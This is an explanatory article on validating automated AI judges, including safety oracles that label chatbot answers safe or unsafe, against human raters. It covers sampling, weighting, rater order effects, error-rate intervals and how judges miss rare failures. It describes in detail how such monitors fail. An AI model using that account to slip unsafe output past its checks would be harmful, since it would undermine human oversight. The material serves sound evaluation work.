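# Checking automated judges of AI output against human raters: error rates, Krippendorff's alpha and Kendall's tau-b

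## What an automated test oracle is and what validating it means

A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether the output of a system under test is acceptable. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace this software testing term to a 1978 work by William Howden. An automated test oracle runs without a person. For ordinary software, it is usually a line of code that compares a result with an expected value. For AI systems, it is often a classifier, a set of rules, or a language model instructed to read another model's answer and pass or fail it. Such an oracle is called an automated judge.

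Researchers use automated judges to score models, guide their training and label data, often on far more outputs than people could read. Because a judge can be wrong, they ask human raters to label a sample of the same outputs. They then compare the two sets of labels using error rates, coefficients such as Krippendorff's alpha, which correct for agreement expected by chance, and rank correlations such as Kendall's tau-b, which measure how similarly two raters order items.

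### The oracle problem

Molinelli, Di Grazia and colleagues define a test case as an input and an oracle in *Do LLMs Generate Useful Test Oracles?*. One test they reproduce creates a binary signal of length 32,767, shifts it by zero places, and asserts that the length is still 32,767. The assertion is the oracle, and the test fails if the program returns any other length.

That works because the programmer knew the answer in advance. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies, illustrates the general difficulty with a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, the function returns false. To judge that correct, a tester needs to know that a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. That rule is easy to find, but for most programs nobody has the right answers to hand, and working them out takes a lot of work. Testers call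 this the oracle problem.

Barr and colleagues give the idea a formal shape. An oracle *D* takes a record *a* of what a tester did to a system and how the system responded, and returns true (acceptable) or false. It may return nothing at all for some records, and a probabilistic version returns a number between 0 and 1. To define what being right would mean, they posit a ground truth *G*, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer, while conceding that no one can know it "in all but the most trivial cases". Two properties then follow:

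- *D* is sound if *D(a)* implies *G(a)*: whatever the oracle accepts really is acceptable, so it never passes a failure.
- *D* is complete if *G(a)* implies *D(a)*: the oracle accepts everything acceptable, so it never raises a false alarm.

In general an oracle cannot have both. The essay *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* therefore treats oracles as useful but fallible heuristics, and takes the names of their two errors, the miss and the false alarm, from decision theory. In its example of a miss, a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4 but takes ten hours, and an oracle that checks only the number passes it. *A Methodological Analysis of Empirical Studies in Quantum Software Testing* (2026) sets out the software testing terms, in which a miss is a false negative and a false alarm is a false positive. "Positive" here means a reported failure, much as a positive medical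 test means a finding of disease. Some work on AI judges instead counts a good answer as the positive, so readers need to check how each paper uses the word.

Open-ended AI output makes the oracle problem worse. A chatbot can decline a dangerous request in many acceptable wordings, and no list of expected strings will cover them all. Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* that the same model may also answer the same question differently on the next attempt, even at settings that should make it deterministic. They propose running the system several times on one input and combining the verdicts by a rule that suits the requirement. If the requirement is to produce valid JSON (a strict data format), a single violation should count as a failure, whereas a requirement to be polite might need only most of the runs to comply.

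Some testers avoid the difficulty by narrowing the question. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness Testing of Large Language Models in Role-Playing*, looked for social bias in models playing roles such as police officer or architect. They worded every yes/no question so that the unbiased answer was "No", and put the unbiased option last in every multiple-choice question, so a fixed rule could mark both. Questions beginning with "why" had no such preset answer. An earlier tool had searched the answers for phrases like "because" and "due to", on the theory that an answer offering reasons had accepted a biased premise. But when a model playing a police officer was asked to explain why people with tattoos are often involved in gangs, its answer supported the stereotype without using any of the phrases, so the rule would have marked it unbiased. For these questions, Li and colleagues used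 a majority vote of three language-model judges.

A language model can also write an oracle for some other mechanism to run. This is more common in ordinary software testing. Of the 83 studies that Mughal and Bilal reviewed, 65 used the model to write a check and 16 used it as the judge. They caution that the popular label "LLM-as-a-judge" describes how the verdict is produced, but not what it is based on, which may be a written specification, criteria that a person supplied, or only what the model learned in training. In the last case, the judge can be wrong without any sign that it is.

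### One oracle at work

ASTRAL, a safety-testing tool (Ugarte, Valle and colleagues, 2025), uses such a judge. One language model writes prompts that the model under test should refuse, across 14 categories such as terrorism and animal abuse. The model under test answers them, and a third language model acts as the oracle. It classifies each answer as safe, unsafe or unknown and gives a reason.

The oracle's instructions, which are a few short paragraphs long, count a refusal on ethical or legal grounds as safe. They include one unsafe example, advice on making dinner guests ill through bad cooking, and one safe example, a polite refusal. The model must ignore whether the information is correct, so it should label a false but harmless answer as safe. The template includes the answer but not the question that prompted it. This works for a long set of instructions on poisoning people, but less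 well for an answer like "Yes, that would work," whose meaning depends on the question.

To choose a model for the job, Ugarte and colleagues collected 706 hand-labelled outputs, 353 safe and 353 unsafe. They ran each of eight candidate models on all of them 20 times, since a language model's verdict on the same text can change from run to run. GPT-3.5 did best. In an average run, it flagged 317.4 of the unsafe outputs, passed 32.5 of them, and raised 8.55 false alarms on the safe ones. LlamaGuard, a model built specifically to detect unsafe content, passed 225.75 of the unsafe outputs. These models are now long out of date, so their ranking is no longer useful, but comparing them with the hand labels showed that one plausible judge can miss about seven times as many failures as another on the same task.

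The same group then used the tool to test a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3-mini. *Early External Safety Testing of OpenAI's o3-mini* (Arrieta, Ugarte and colleagues, 2025) reports that the oracle judged responses to 10,080 prompts and labelled 9,929 safe, 122 unsafe and 29 unknown. The researchers read the 151 responses labelled unsafe or unknown and confirmed 87 failures, of which the oracle had labelled 79 unsafe and 8 unknown. The other 43 responses it had labelled unsafe were false positives.

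They did not read the responses that the oracle had called safe, because there were too many. OpenAI's interface had blocked 4,491 of those requests, which leaves 5,438 answers that the oracle passed and no one checked. The 87 failures are therefore only the ones found, and the number missed is unknown. If the oracle missed unsafe answers as often as it did in the earlier trial, there would be about eight more among the answers it passed. But the earlier answers came from GPT-3.5, and a newer model's rarer failures may well be subtler and harder to catch.

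Checking a sample of the passes would have helped. Mughal and Bilal did this with a different kind of automated judge, a language model that screened 2,245 papers for their review. Two people who hadn't seen the model's decisions screened all 178 papers it had kept and 207 of the 2,067 it had discarded. They overturned one of the 207 rejections. That implies about nine wrongly discarded papers among the 1,860 that nobody rechecked, though the true number could plausibly be anything from none to about fifty.

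### The human side of the comparison

The validation set is the set of items that both the judge and human raters have judged. Each item needs a reference label, the single human verdict used to score the judge. This label is usually the raters' majority vote, or else the outcome of a discussion among them. Three of the o3-mini testers settled their borderline cases by discussion.

The reference label is an imperfect stand-in for the ground truth *G*. Arrieta and colleagues, who work in Spain, noted that readers in other countries might find nothing wrong with an o3-mini response that argued in favour of civilian use of firearms. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that assuming a single true oracle is unreasonable for ordinary programs too, since one engineer's idea of correct behaviour may differ from another's. For practical purposes, it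 lets a code change's author decide. A majority vote is a similar convention that gives every item one answer so that errors can be counted.

A judge can also fail by being unreliable or by being invalid, and comparing it with people reveals some failures better than others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. Reliability concerns random error, and a reliable judge gives the same verdict when it sees the same item again. Validity concerns systematic error, and a valid judge measures what its users want to measure. Bathroom scales that always read three kilos too heavy are reliable but not valid.

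The equivalent happens with AI judges. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) examines a system of several cooperating language models in which a judge was supposed to count falsehoods that a model had asserted. The judge instead counted any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalised models for reporting a teammate's mistake. Labels from three capable judges reproduced the error when scored the same way. The fault was in the question, so a better judge would not have fixed it. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) found a related gap across seven judges. They scored 0.945 for keeping their verdicts steady when an edit left the relevant quality of a text unchanged, but only 0.319 for responding to small edits that altered it.

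Agreement with human raters is evidence of what measurement theorists call convergent validity, meaning that a new measure gives results in line with an accepted one. This evidence is only as good as the accepted measure. If the raters worked from vague instructions, as Chehbouni and colleagues say has often happened in the evaluation of generated text, then the quality they rated was never clearly defined, and a judge's agreement with them doesn't establish what the judge measures.

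### Kinds of scale

Which statistic suits a comparison depends on the form of the verdicts. Four forms cover most cases.

| Scale | Example | What a disagreement looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Pass or fail | The two verdicts differ |
| Unordered categories | Type of harm: fraud, self-harm, hate speech | The two categories differ, and no mismatch is worse than another |
| Ordered scores | Fluency from 1 to 5 | The scores differ by more or less: 1 against 5 is worse than 4 against 5 |
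| Pairwise preference | Answer A is better than answer B | The preferred answers differ |

A pairwise preference doesn't show how good either answer is, and both may be dreadful. ASTRAL's "unknown" output raises a smaller, related problem, because evaluators must decide beforehand whether to count it as a pass, a failure, a separate category or a missing value. The choice affects the result, since 8 of the 29 unknowns in the o3-mini test were real failures.

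Human raters and automated judges also don't always use the same scale. SummEval, a widely used benchmark of text summaries, contains human ratings of fluency from 1 to 5, given by raters who looked at five summaries together. Chehbouni and colleagues found later studies that asked language models to rate fluency from 1 to 3, 1 to 10 or 1 to 100, or to pick the more fluent of two summaries. It makes no sense to check whether a score out of 100 equals a score out of 5, but it is still useful to check whether both put the summaries in the same order.

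### A worked example

Suppose a chatbot has produced 10,000 responses and an automated judge marks each one as a pass or a failure. To find out how far to trust the judge, its owners draw a validation set of 200 responses at random, and three people independently label each one. The majority vote is the reference label. By this standard, there are 40 failures and 160 passes, so the prevalence of failures, meaning their share of the validation set, is 20%. The judge correctly marks 30 of the 40 failures and wrongly marks 16 of the 160 passes as failures.

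| | Human majority: failure | Human majority: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: failure** | 30 true positives | 16 false positives | 46 |
| **Judge: pass** | 10 false negatives | 144 true negatives | 154 |
| **Total** | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The columns show what people decided, and the rows show what the judge decided. The 10 false negatives are failures that the judge missed, and the 16 false positives are outputs that it wrongly flagged as failures. In the o3-mini test, the researchers filled in both cells of the equivalent top row but left the bottom row as a single total.

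A validation has to answer three questions about the judge:

- **What errors does it make?** The misses and the false alarms need separate rates, because they have different costs. A missed failure may reach the public, while a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time.
- **Does it agree with people beyond chance?** The judge matches the majority on 174 of the 200 responses, which sounds impressive until one notices that a program passing everything would match on 160. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are attempts to allow for this.
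- **Does it order outputs as people do?** This matters most when the judge gives scores and its users want to know which of two responses, or two chatbots, is better. Kendall's tau-b addresses it.

A judge can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, a judge that scores every response one point lower than people do will rank the responses exactly as people would, but may fail many that people would pass.

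## Choosing the items and showing them to human raters

In the worked example, the chatbot's owners drew 200 of the 10,000 responses at random, each with the same chance of selection. This design, simple random sampling, is the easiest to analyse because every share in the sample estimates the same share in the population. The owners can use it to estimate the prevalence of failures, the judge's false-negative rate (FNR, the share of true failures that it passes), its false-positive rate (FPR, the share of acceptable responses that it flags) and how often it agrees with people overall.

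The drawback is that finding enough failures takes many labels when failures are rare. A set of 200 labeled responses would include about 40 failures at a prevalence of 20%, but only about four at 2%, and the raters would then spend nearly all their time on acceptable responses. Evaluators therefore often sample some kinds of response more heavily than others.

### Stratified samples and their weights

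In stratified sampling, evaluators divide the population into groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. They can define the strata by anything known beforehand, such as the topic or language of a response. For example, this ensures that the sample includes enough responses in a rare language to estimate the judge's error rates in it.

The judge's own verdict can also define the strata. Suppose the judge flags 2,300 of the 10,000 responses as failures and passes the other 7,700. Raters check 100 from each group and find 65 failures among the flagged responses and 6 among the unflagged ones. Using these raw counts, the judge missed 6 of 71 failures, but this FNR of 8.5% is too low because the sample includes one in 23 of the flagged responses and only one in 77 of the unflagged ones. Each miss that the raters found represents about 77 misses in the full set.

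| | Responses checked | Failures found | Responses each one stands for | Estimated failures in all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 100 | 65 | 23 | 1,495 |
| **Unflagged** | 100 | 6 | 77 | 462 |
| **Total** | 200 | 71 | | 1,957 |

The weighted FNR is 462/1,957, or 23.6%, close to the 25% from the simple random sample. The same weights lower the FPR from 27.1% to 10.0% and the prevalence from 35.5% to 19.6%. Without them, the judge would appear to miss far fewer failures than it does and to wrongly flag far more acceptable responses.

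The difference can be large in real studies too. Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, studied language models that recommend films, toys and local businesses, and sometimes recommend ones missing from the catalogue. An automated judge decided whether each title matched a catalogue entry, and Ravikumar stratified the validation sample by the judge's decision. The annotator labelled 201 titles, and 36% of them were not in the catalogue. After weighting back to the 1,200 recommendations from which the sample was drawn, the figure was 21%.

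Weights can't rescue a sample that leaves a group out altogether. The choice of sample therefore settles which quantities evaluators can estimate at all:

| What raters label | Quantities it gives directly | Quantities it gives after weighting | Quantities it can't give |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple random sample | All the rates | | |
| Samples from each topic or language | Rates within each stratum | Rates for the whole population | |
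| Samples of flagged and unflagged responses | Share of each group that are failures | FNR, FPR, prevalence | |
| Flagged responses only | Share of flags that are correct | | FNR, FPR, prevalence |
| Chosen numbers of known failures and known passes | FNR, FPR | | Prevalence, share of flags that are correct |

Ugarte and colleagues chose their oracle using a half-safe, half-unsafe set, which belongs in the last row. On that set, 97% of GPT-3.5's "unsafe" verdicts were right, but only 65% were right when the oracle later judged o3-mini's answers. One likely reason is that unsafe answers were rare in the later test, so there were far more safe answers to wrongly flag.

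### Samples in three published validations

In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested how compressing a language model affects its answers to financial questions. A DeepSeek model judged whether the numerical answers were right. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, re-marked 3,000 of the responses and disagreed with DeepSeek on 252. One of the researchers then labelled all 252 disagreements and a sample of 252 agreements.

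When two judges give opposite yes/no verdicts, one must be wrong, so human labels on the disagreements show which judge is better. The researcher sided with DeepSeek over Claude about three times in five. Disagreements made up half of the labelled sample but only 8.4% of the 3,000 responses, so each labelled agreement has to count as about 11 responses and each disagreement as one. With those weights, DeepSeek matched the human labels 91.4% of the time and Claude 90.0%. Without them, DeepSeek's figure would have been roughly 77%.

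Labelling only the disagreements would also have missed every error the two judges shared. The published figures imply roughly 150 such errors in the 3,000 responses, more than the 100 or so that DeepSeek made alone. The main weakness of the design is that one person, an author of the paper, supplied every label.

*EvoWeb* (Nukrai, Alon and colleagues, 2026) checked its automated judge on a sample balanced by type of test. In this benchmark, a coding agent keeps adding features to a web application, and the judge operates the application in a browser and marks each test as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. The researchers randomly selected 300 test runs: 100 of new features, 100 of how a new feature works with an older one, and 100 of older features. Engineers labelled these runs without seeing the judge's verdicts and gave the same mark as the judge in 87.7% of cases.

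The benchmark runs three tests of new features for every test of each of the other two types. The audit sample has a different mix, so its pooled results don't directly describe the benchmark. The difference hardly affects agreement, which was 87%, 88% and 88% for the three types, but it matters more for leniency. On a scale from 0 to 1, the judge's average mark in the sample was 0.023 higher than the engineers'. Weighting by the benchmark's mix roughly halves this small gap, to about 0.012, because the judge was more lenient on the two types that the sample over-represents.

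*RAG-TESTER* (Maiztegui, Ayerdi and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that look up documents to answer questions. The judge, GPT-4.1 Nano, flagged 41,926 failures in 144,000 test runs. The team checked 382 of the flagged runs and counted 308 as real failures and 74 as false alarms, so 80.6% of the flags in the sample were correct.

As in the o3-mini test, nobody checked the runs that the judge had passed, which numbered roughly 102,000 here. The FNR would be about 6% if one in 50 of those runs was a failure, and about 38% if one in five was. The 382 labels are equally consistent with both rates.

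Four larger language models produced most of the labels by voting on each flagged run, and the researchers reviewed only the six runs where the vote was unclear. The 80.6% therefore mostly measures how often a small language model agrees with larger ones. That is a weaker standard than agreement with people, because language models can share mistakes. In the financial study, both judges were wrong on nearly 6% of the responses where they agreed.

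In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral students examine 300 of 1,110 test inputs that an automated check had rejected. The students worked independently and did not know how each input had been generated. Both considered about 3.6% of the rejected inputs valid, after the results were weighted by stratum, which gives a fair idea of how often the check's rejections were wrong. But the sample contained no accepted inputs, so even better labels could not have shown how many invalid inputs the check had accepted.

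### How many failures the sample needs

Maiztegui and colleagues chose their sample size with Cochran's formula, a standard rule in survey research. For a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, the formula gives about 385 items, however large the population. That margin applies to a share of the whole sample, but the FNR is a share of the failures alone, so its precision depends on how many failures the sample contains.

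In the worked example, the judge missed 10 of 40 failures. The 95% confidence interval, a range of rates reasonably compatible with that result, runs from about 14% to 40%. The other 160 labels do not narrow it because those responses were not failures. To estimate an FNR near 25% to within five percentage points, raters would need to label about 290 failures. With simple random sampling, that means labeling about 1,450 responses at a prevalence of 20%, and about 14,500 at 2%.

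Published validations often contain few failures relative to their total number of items. The engineers who checked EvoWeb labelled 300 test runs but marked only 62 as outright failures. The judge failed 48 of those, gave 7 partial credit and passed 7. Its FNR is therefore 11% if partial credit counts as a fail and 23% if it counts as a pass, and both rates are based on only 62 runs. In the film part of Ravikumar's sample, only three titles were missing from the catalogue, and an FNR based on three failures can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

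Sampling by verdict, with an even split between flagged and unflagged responses, doesn't make the FNR estimate more precise, even though it turned up 71 failures from 200 labels instead of 40. The estimate depends mainly on the six failures among the unflagged responses, and one more or one fewer would move it by about three points. Its confidence interval, roughly 13% to 39%, is as wide as the one from the simple random sample.

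Checking more of the unflagged responses works better. With 40 flagged and 160 unflagged responses, the margin of error on the FNR would fall from about 14 percentage points to 12. A second judge can help further, because misses are likely to be found among responses that one judge passes and the other flags. Sampling flagged responses heavily makes more sense when the main goal is to estimate how many of the flags are correct.

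### How order changes the labels

The order in which raters see the items can affect the labels. Raters get tired and read later items less carefully, and their standards may drift over hours or days. Each item can also change how the next one looks, so a mediocre answer may seem good after a dreadful one.

*Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes an experiment that measured how an item's position affects its score. The researchers had 240 workers score the same five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders, so every item appeared equally often in every position. The two worst items scored lower the later they appeared, while the best item scored somewhat higher. Workers kept their scores closer together at the start, perhaps because they were saving the extremes for better or worse items.

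*Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) examined how the previous item affects a rater's score for the current one. In one dataset, at least 15 workers had scored each batch of 100 machine translations, all in the same order. Translations scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a bad translation than after a good one. Averaging the scores of 15 workers only reduced the gap to 0.12, because they had all seen each translation after the same predecessor, and averaging doesn't cancel an error that all the raters share.

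Mathur and colleagues found the opposite effect on questions with two possible answers. Workers deciding which of two events came first were less likely to choose the answer they had just given. Among the more accurate workers, having just given an answer lowered the odds of giving it again by about two-fifths. One explanation is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of identical results is due to end. Another is that workers judged each item by contrast with the previous one.

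The same effect could distort pass/fail labels. Suppose the raters in the example see all 100 flagged responses first and then the 100 unflagged ones. After so many bad responses, a borderline one may look acceptable. If the raters pass two of the six failures in the unflagged group, the estimated FNR falls from 23.6% to 17.1%, although the judge hasn't changed.

Drift in a rater's labelling is harder to notice. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled uses of antithesis in research papers, and one of the labels was "annoying". One annotator's rate of "annoying" labels on recent papers was flat within each batch but rose from 5.6% in the first batch to 10.0% in the second, which was labelled on a different day.

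### Spreading order effects over the items

The first remedy is to have raters practise before their scores count. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters began with five practice questions whose example answers covered the whole scale from 1 to 5, which gave them a sense of the range. Mathur and colleagues' results suggest that practice is worthwhile, because among good workers the previous translation's influence was about three times as strong in the first third of a batch as in the last third. To limit fatigue, the response-drift study also allowed no more than 60 evaluations per session and told raters to take breaks.

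Next, evaluators should mix the flagged and unflagged responses and shuffle them separately for each rater. If all three raters see the same order, they may all read a passable response right after a terrible one and misjudge it in the same way, which would make the majority vote wrong too. With separate orders, the passable response will usually follow a different response for each rater, so their errors are more likely to cancel out.

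If raters work under two or more conditions, evaluators should interleave the conditions. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanation helps people tell if its answer to a maths problem is right. Each of the 19 participants judged eight answers with explanations and eight without, strictly alternating between the two, and never saw the same problem twice. If all the explained answers had come last, tiredness would have affected mainly those. But every session opened with an explained answer, so any effect specific to the first item fell only on that condition. Starting half of the sessions with an unexplained answer would have fixed this.

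With more than two conditions, evaluators can use a balanced Latin square, a set of orders in which each condition appears equally often in each position and follows each of the others equally often. The response-drift study used one for the models it compared.

Repeating items shows how consistently each rater applies the labels. In the antithesis study, 80 items appeared twice, and the annotators were not told. One annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of them and the other on 67. Changes mostly in one direction would suggest that a rater was becoming stricter rather than just being inconsistent. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which gives no sign of a trend. In *IMPACTeen* (2026), a dataset of messages to and from teenagers, annotators labelled 30 texts, then about 175 others, and then the original 30 again, without access to their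 earlier answers.

In pairwise comparisons, the side on which an answer appears can influence both people and language-model judges. In language-model judges, this is called position bias. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, compared 30 models' answers to questions in ten Indian languages. They showed each model equally often as answer A and answer B, so that a general preference for A would not favour any model. They also repeated 10% of the pairs with the sides swapped. A rater who judges by content should choose the same answer both times, so choosing A both times suggests that position affected the choice.

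Randomising the order of items spreads an order effect over them, so that it no longer favours particular items, but it still affects each label. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one annotator noticed that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they gave the next ones lower subjectivity scores than they otherwise might have. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, and the researchers suspect that this explains part of the disagreement between them. Separate orders can therefore make raters look less consistent with one another, even though they make the combined labels fairer.

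Randomising the order of items doesn't correct a general shift in raters' standards. If raters become stricter halfway through, a random order spreads the extra failures evenly across the systems or judges being compared, so the comparison remains reasonably fair, but the overall failure rate still comes out too high.

### What raters should and shouldn't see

Raters should not know the judge's verdict, because people tend to lean towards an answer they have already seen. This tendency, called anchoring, makes the judge look more accurate than it is.

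The labelling form in Ravikumar's audit displayed the verdict. A second round of labelling, with the verdict hidden, covered 59 of the items and matched the original labels on 94.9% of them. The second form also offered a partly different list of catalogue entries, so nobody can tell which change caused the few disagreements, or whether one change masked the other's effect. With so few items, the check had only a 35% chance of detecting a ten-point effect. Ravikumar concludes that the two sets of labels agree closely, but doesn't claim that there was no anchoring. A cleaner test would have randomly assigned items to forms that differed only in whether they showed the verdict, though hiding the verdict from the start is simpler.

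Raters also shouldn't know which system produced a response. If they expect a famous model to do well, they may forgive its mistakes, and the judge's correct flags will then look like false alarms. Watts and colleagues hid the models' names for this reason, and the researcher who labelled the financial answers didn't know which compressed model had written each one. It also makes sense not to tell raters what share of the sample the judge flagged. If they expect half of the responses to be failures, they may adjust their labels to fit.

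Raters need enough evidence to catch the judge's mistakes, and it should not all come from the judge. In an earlier round of Ravikumar's audit, the annotator chose from catalogue entries that the matching program under test had found. If the program had not found the right entry, the annotator couldn't see it. As a result, the program appeared never to report a real title as missing on the catalogue where it actually made the most errors. Ravikumar discarded those labels and built a separate search to supply the entries.

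EvoWeb's engineers faced a milder version of this problem, because they worked mainly from screenshots that the automated judge had taken. The screenshots were enough for 261 of the 300 test runs, and the engineers agreed with the judge on 95% of those. For the other 39 they had to open the application themselves, and agreement fell to 38.5%. Some drop was likely, because these were the unclear cases. These 39 runs account for 24 of the 37 disagreements in the validation.

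## False-negative and false-positive rates

The FNR measures the judge's misses, and the FPR measures its false alarms. Many papers instead report sensitivity (also called recall), which is 1 minus the FNR, and specificity, which is 1 minus the FPR. Precision is the share of the judge's flags that are correct, and accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that match the reference label. These measures have the following values in the worked example.

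| Measure | Calculation | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FNR** | 10 of 40 failures passed | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| **FPR** | 16 of 160 acceptable responses flagged | 10% | 6% to 16% |
| **Precision** | 30 of 46 flags right | 65% | 51% to 77% |
| **Accuracy** | 174 of 200 verdicts right | 87% | 82% to 91% |

The last column gives Wilson intervals. For an observed rate *p* among *n* items, the two ends are

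(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

The interval contains every true rate that would put the observed rate within 1.96 standard errors of it. If the judge's true FNR were 14.2%, the lower end before rounding, the rate measured on a sample of 40 failures would have a standard error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the observed 25% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true rate. At the upper end, 40.2%, the observed rate would be 1.96 standard errors below the true rate. Unlike the simpler textbook formula, Wilson's still gives a sensible range when the judge makes no errors.

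The FNR's interval is almost three times as wide as the FPR's, mainly because there are a quarter as many failures as acceptable responses, which doubles the width. The rest of the difference arises because a rate near 50% varies more by chance than one near zero.

These intervals account for sampling error but not for mistakes in the reference labels. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) tested judges on answers that either repeated or avoided a planted false claim, and counted any flag on an answer that avoided the claim as a false alarm. Human reviewers checked 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that none were genuine. In 22 of them, the judge had correctly flagged a different factual error. An FPR calculated from the original labels would have mostly reflected their narrow definition of an error, regardless of sample size.

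### What counts as positive, and out of how many

Two papers can use the same term for different errors. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to write checkers, programs that scan code for a particular kind of security flaw. A language model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether each checker captured the logic of the flaw. Three people independently labelled 100 of the checkers written for C and C++ code, and their majority vote was the reference label.

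| | People reject | People accept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge rejects** | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| **Judge accepts** | 7 | 59 | 66 |
| **Total** | 37 | 63 | 100 |

The judge accepted 7 of the 37 bad checkers, an FNR of 18.9%, and rejected 4 of the 63 good ones, an FPR of 6.3%. He and colleagues count an accepted checker as the positive, which reverses the two labels. A reader who assumed that "positive" meant a reported failure would conclude that the judge missed only 6% of the bad checkers. When the judge decides whether a checker's warnings are bogus, they count a bogus warning as the positive, so the word changes meaning within the same set of results.

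The denominator causes just as much confusion, because papers use names like "false-positive rate" for three different fractions. In the worked example, the 16 false alarms are 10% of the acceptable responses, 8% of all responses and 35% of the flags. He and colleagues use the third kind of fraction for the checkers themselves, dividing false warnings by all warnings raised.

Dividing errors by all items, rather than by the items in the relevant class, makes them look rarer, especially when that class is small. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) introduced a Google DeepMind benchmark in which AI agents produce professional documents, such as spreadsheets and engineering reports, and a judge marks each one against a list of criteria. On a sample from 50 tasks, the judge wrongly passed 2.4% of all criteria, based on the majority vote of three experts. The experts had failed only 34.2%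 of the criteria, so the FNR was 7.1%, about three times as high. The judge wrongly failed 1.4% of all criteria, which gives an FPR of 2.1%.

Singh and colleagues report both versions, and the difference matters when the mix of criteria changes. They balanced their sample by removing some of the easy passes. On the benchmark's routine criteria, which leading models pass more than 95% of the time, a judge with the same FNR would produce false passes on fewer than 0.4% of criteria because there would be fewer failures to miss.

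The interval for the FNR, 3.6% to 11.4%, comes from repeatedly resampling whole tasks. A judge that misreads one document may get several criteria wrong as a result, so the criteria aren't independent. A Wilson interval that assumed they were would probably be too narrow.

### When failures are rare

Precision depends heavily on prevalence. The table applies the worked example's error rates, an FNR of 25% and an FPR of 10%, to 1,000 responses at four levels of prevalence.

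| Prevalence | Failures caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 375 | 50 | 88% | 82.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 150 | 80 | 65% | 87% | 80% |
| 2% | 15 | 98 | 13% | 89.7% | 98% |
| 0.4% | 3 | 100 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.6% |

At 2% prevalence, only 15 of the 113 flags are right. The judge's error rates are the same as before, but there are now 980 acceptable responses it could mistakenly flag and only 20 failures to find. Accuracy rises slightly while precision falls sharply, and a program that passed every response would be more accurate than the judge at this prevalence. For half of the flags to be right, the FPR would have to fall from 10% to about 1.5%.

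*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this happening at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The study ran 21 judges, each looking for one kind of failure, on 2,482 test cases. The judges raised 4,002 flags, of which only 24 were right, a precision of 0.6%. Yet the FPR was under 8%, lower than in the worked example, because the judges gave about 52,000 verdicts in total.

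The team then chose a model for each judge separately and rewrote many instructions so that only clear, serious failures counted. For most judges, they also required several runs to agree before raising a flag. This left 88 flags, of which 43 were correct. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because fixed rules helped sort the first set of flags while people read all of the second, but the improvement is far too large to be explained by this difference.

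This arithmetic holds the FNR and FPR fixed while prevalence changes, but in practice they can also change, because a new set of responses may be easier or harder to judge. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) checked a safety judge against one author's labels on 200 responses. The judge had an accuracy of 80.0%, a precision of 81.1% and a recall of 76.0%. Those figures imply that the author labeled 96 responses as failures, and that the judge missed 23 of them and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 104, an FPR of 16%.

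A judge with that FPR and recall would flag at least 16% of any large set of responses, even if none of them was unsafe. But in the main experiment, it flagged only 7.5% of one model's responses and 0.63% of another's. Its FPR must therefore have been much lower than in the validation, probably because the validation set contained a larger share of borderline or flagged responses. Sampling by verdict can have this effect if evaluators don't weight the results. Evaluators should check that a judge's validated error rates are at least compatible with how often it flags responses in use.

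### Judges that pass too much

A judge can also have high accuracy and still miss most failures. In *Beyond Consensus*, a 2025 study led from the National University of Singapore, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues had 14 language models judge feedback on 366 buggy programs written by high-school students. The feedback came from the same models or other ones. Experts had labelled 5,973 pieces of feedback from six models, of which only 453 (7.6%) were invalid.

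Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues count valid feedback as the positive, so they call this a high true-positive rate and a low true-negative rate. In the terms used here, these judges had an FPR below 4% and an FNR above 75%. A judge exactly at those limits would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that approved everything.

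Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, the most of any judge, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid feedback. Its accuracy works out to about 82%, so anyone choosing the most accurate judge would have picked one that caught less than half as much invalid feedback.

Combining the judges' votes helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting anything that at least four of the 14 judges rejected caught 30.9%, but also rejected 4.5% of the valid feedback. All 14 judges accepted the same invalid feedback in more than a quarter of cases, so no voting threshold could have caught it.

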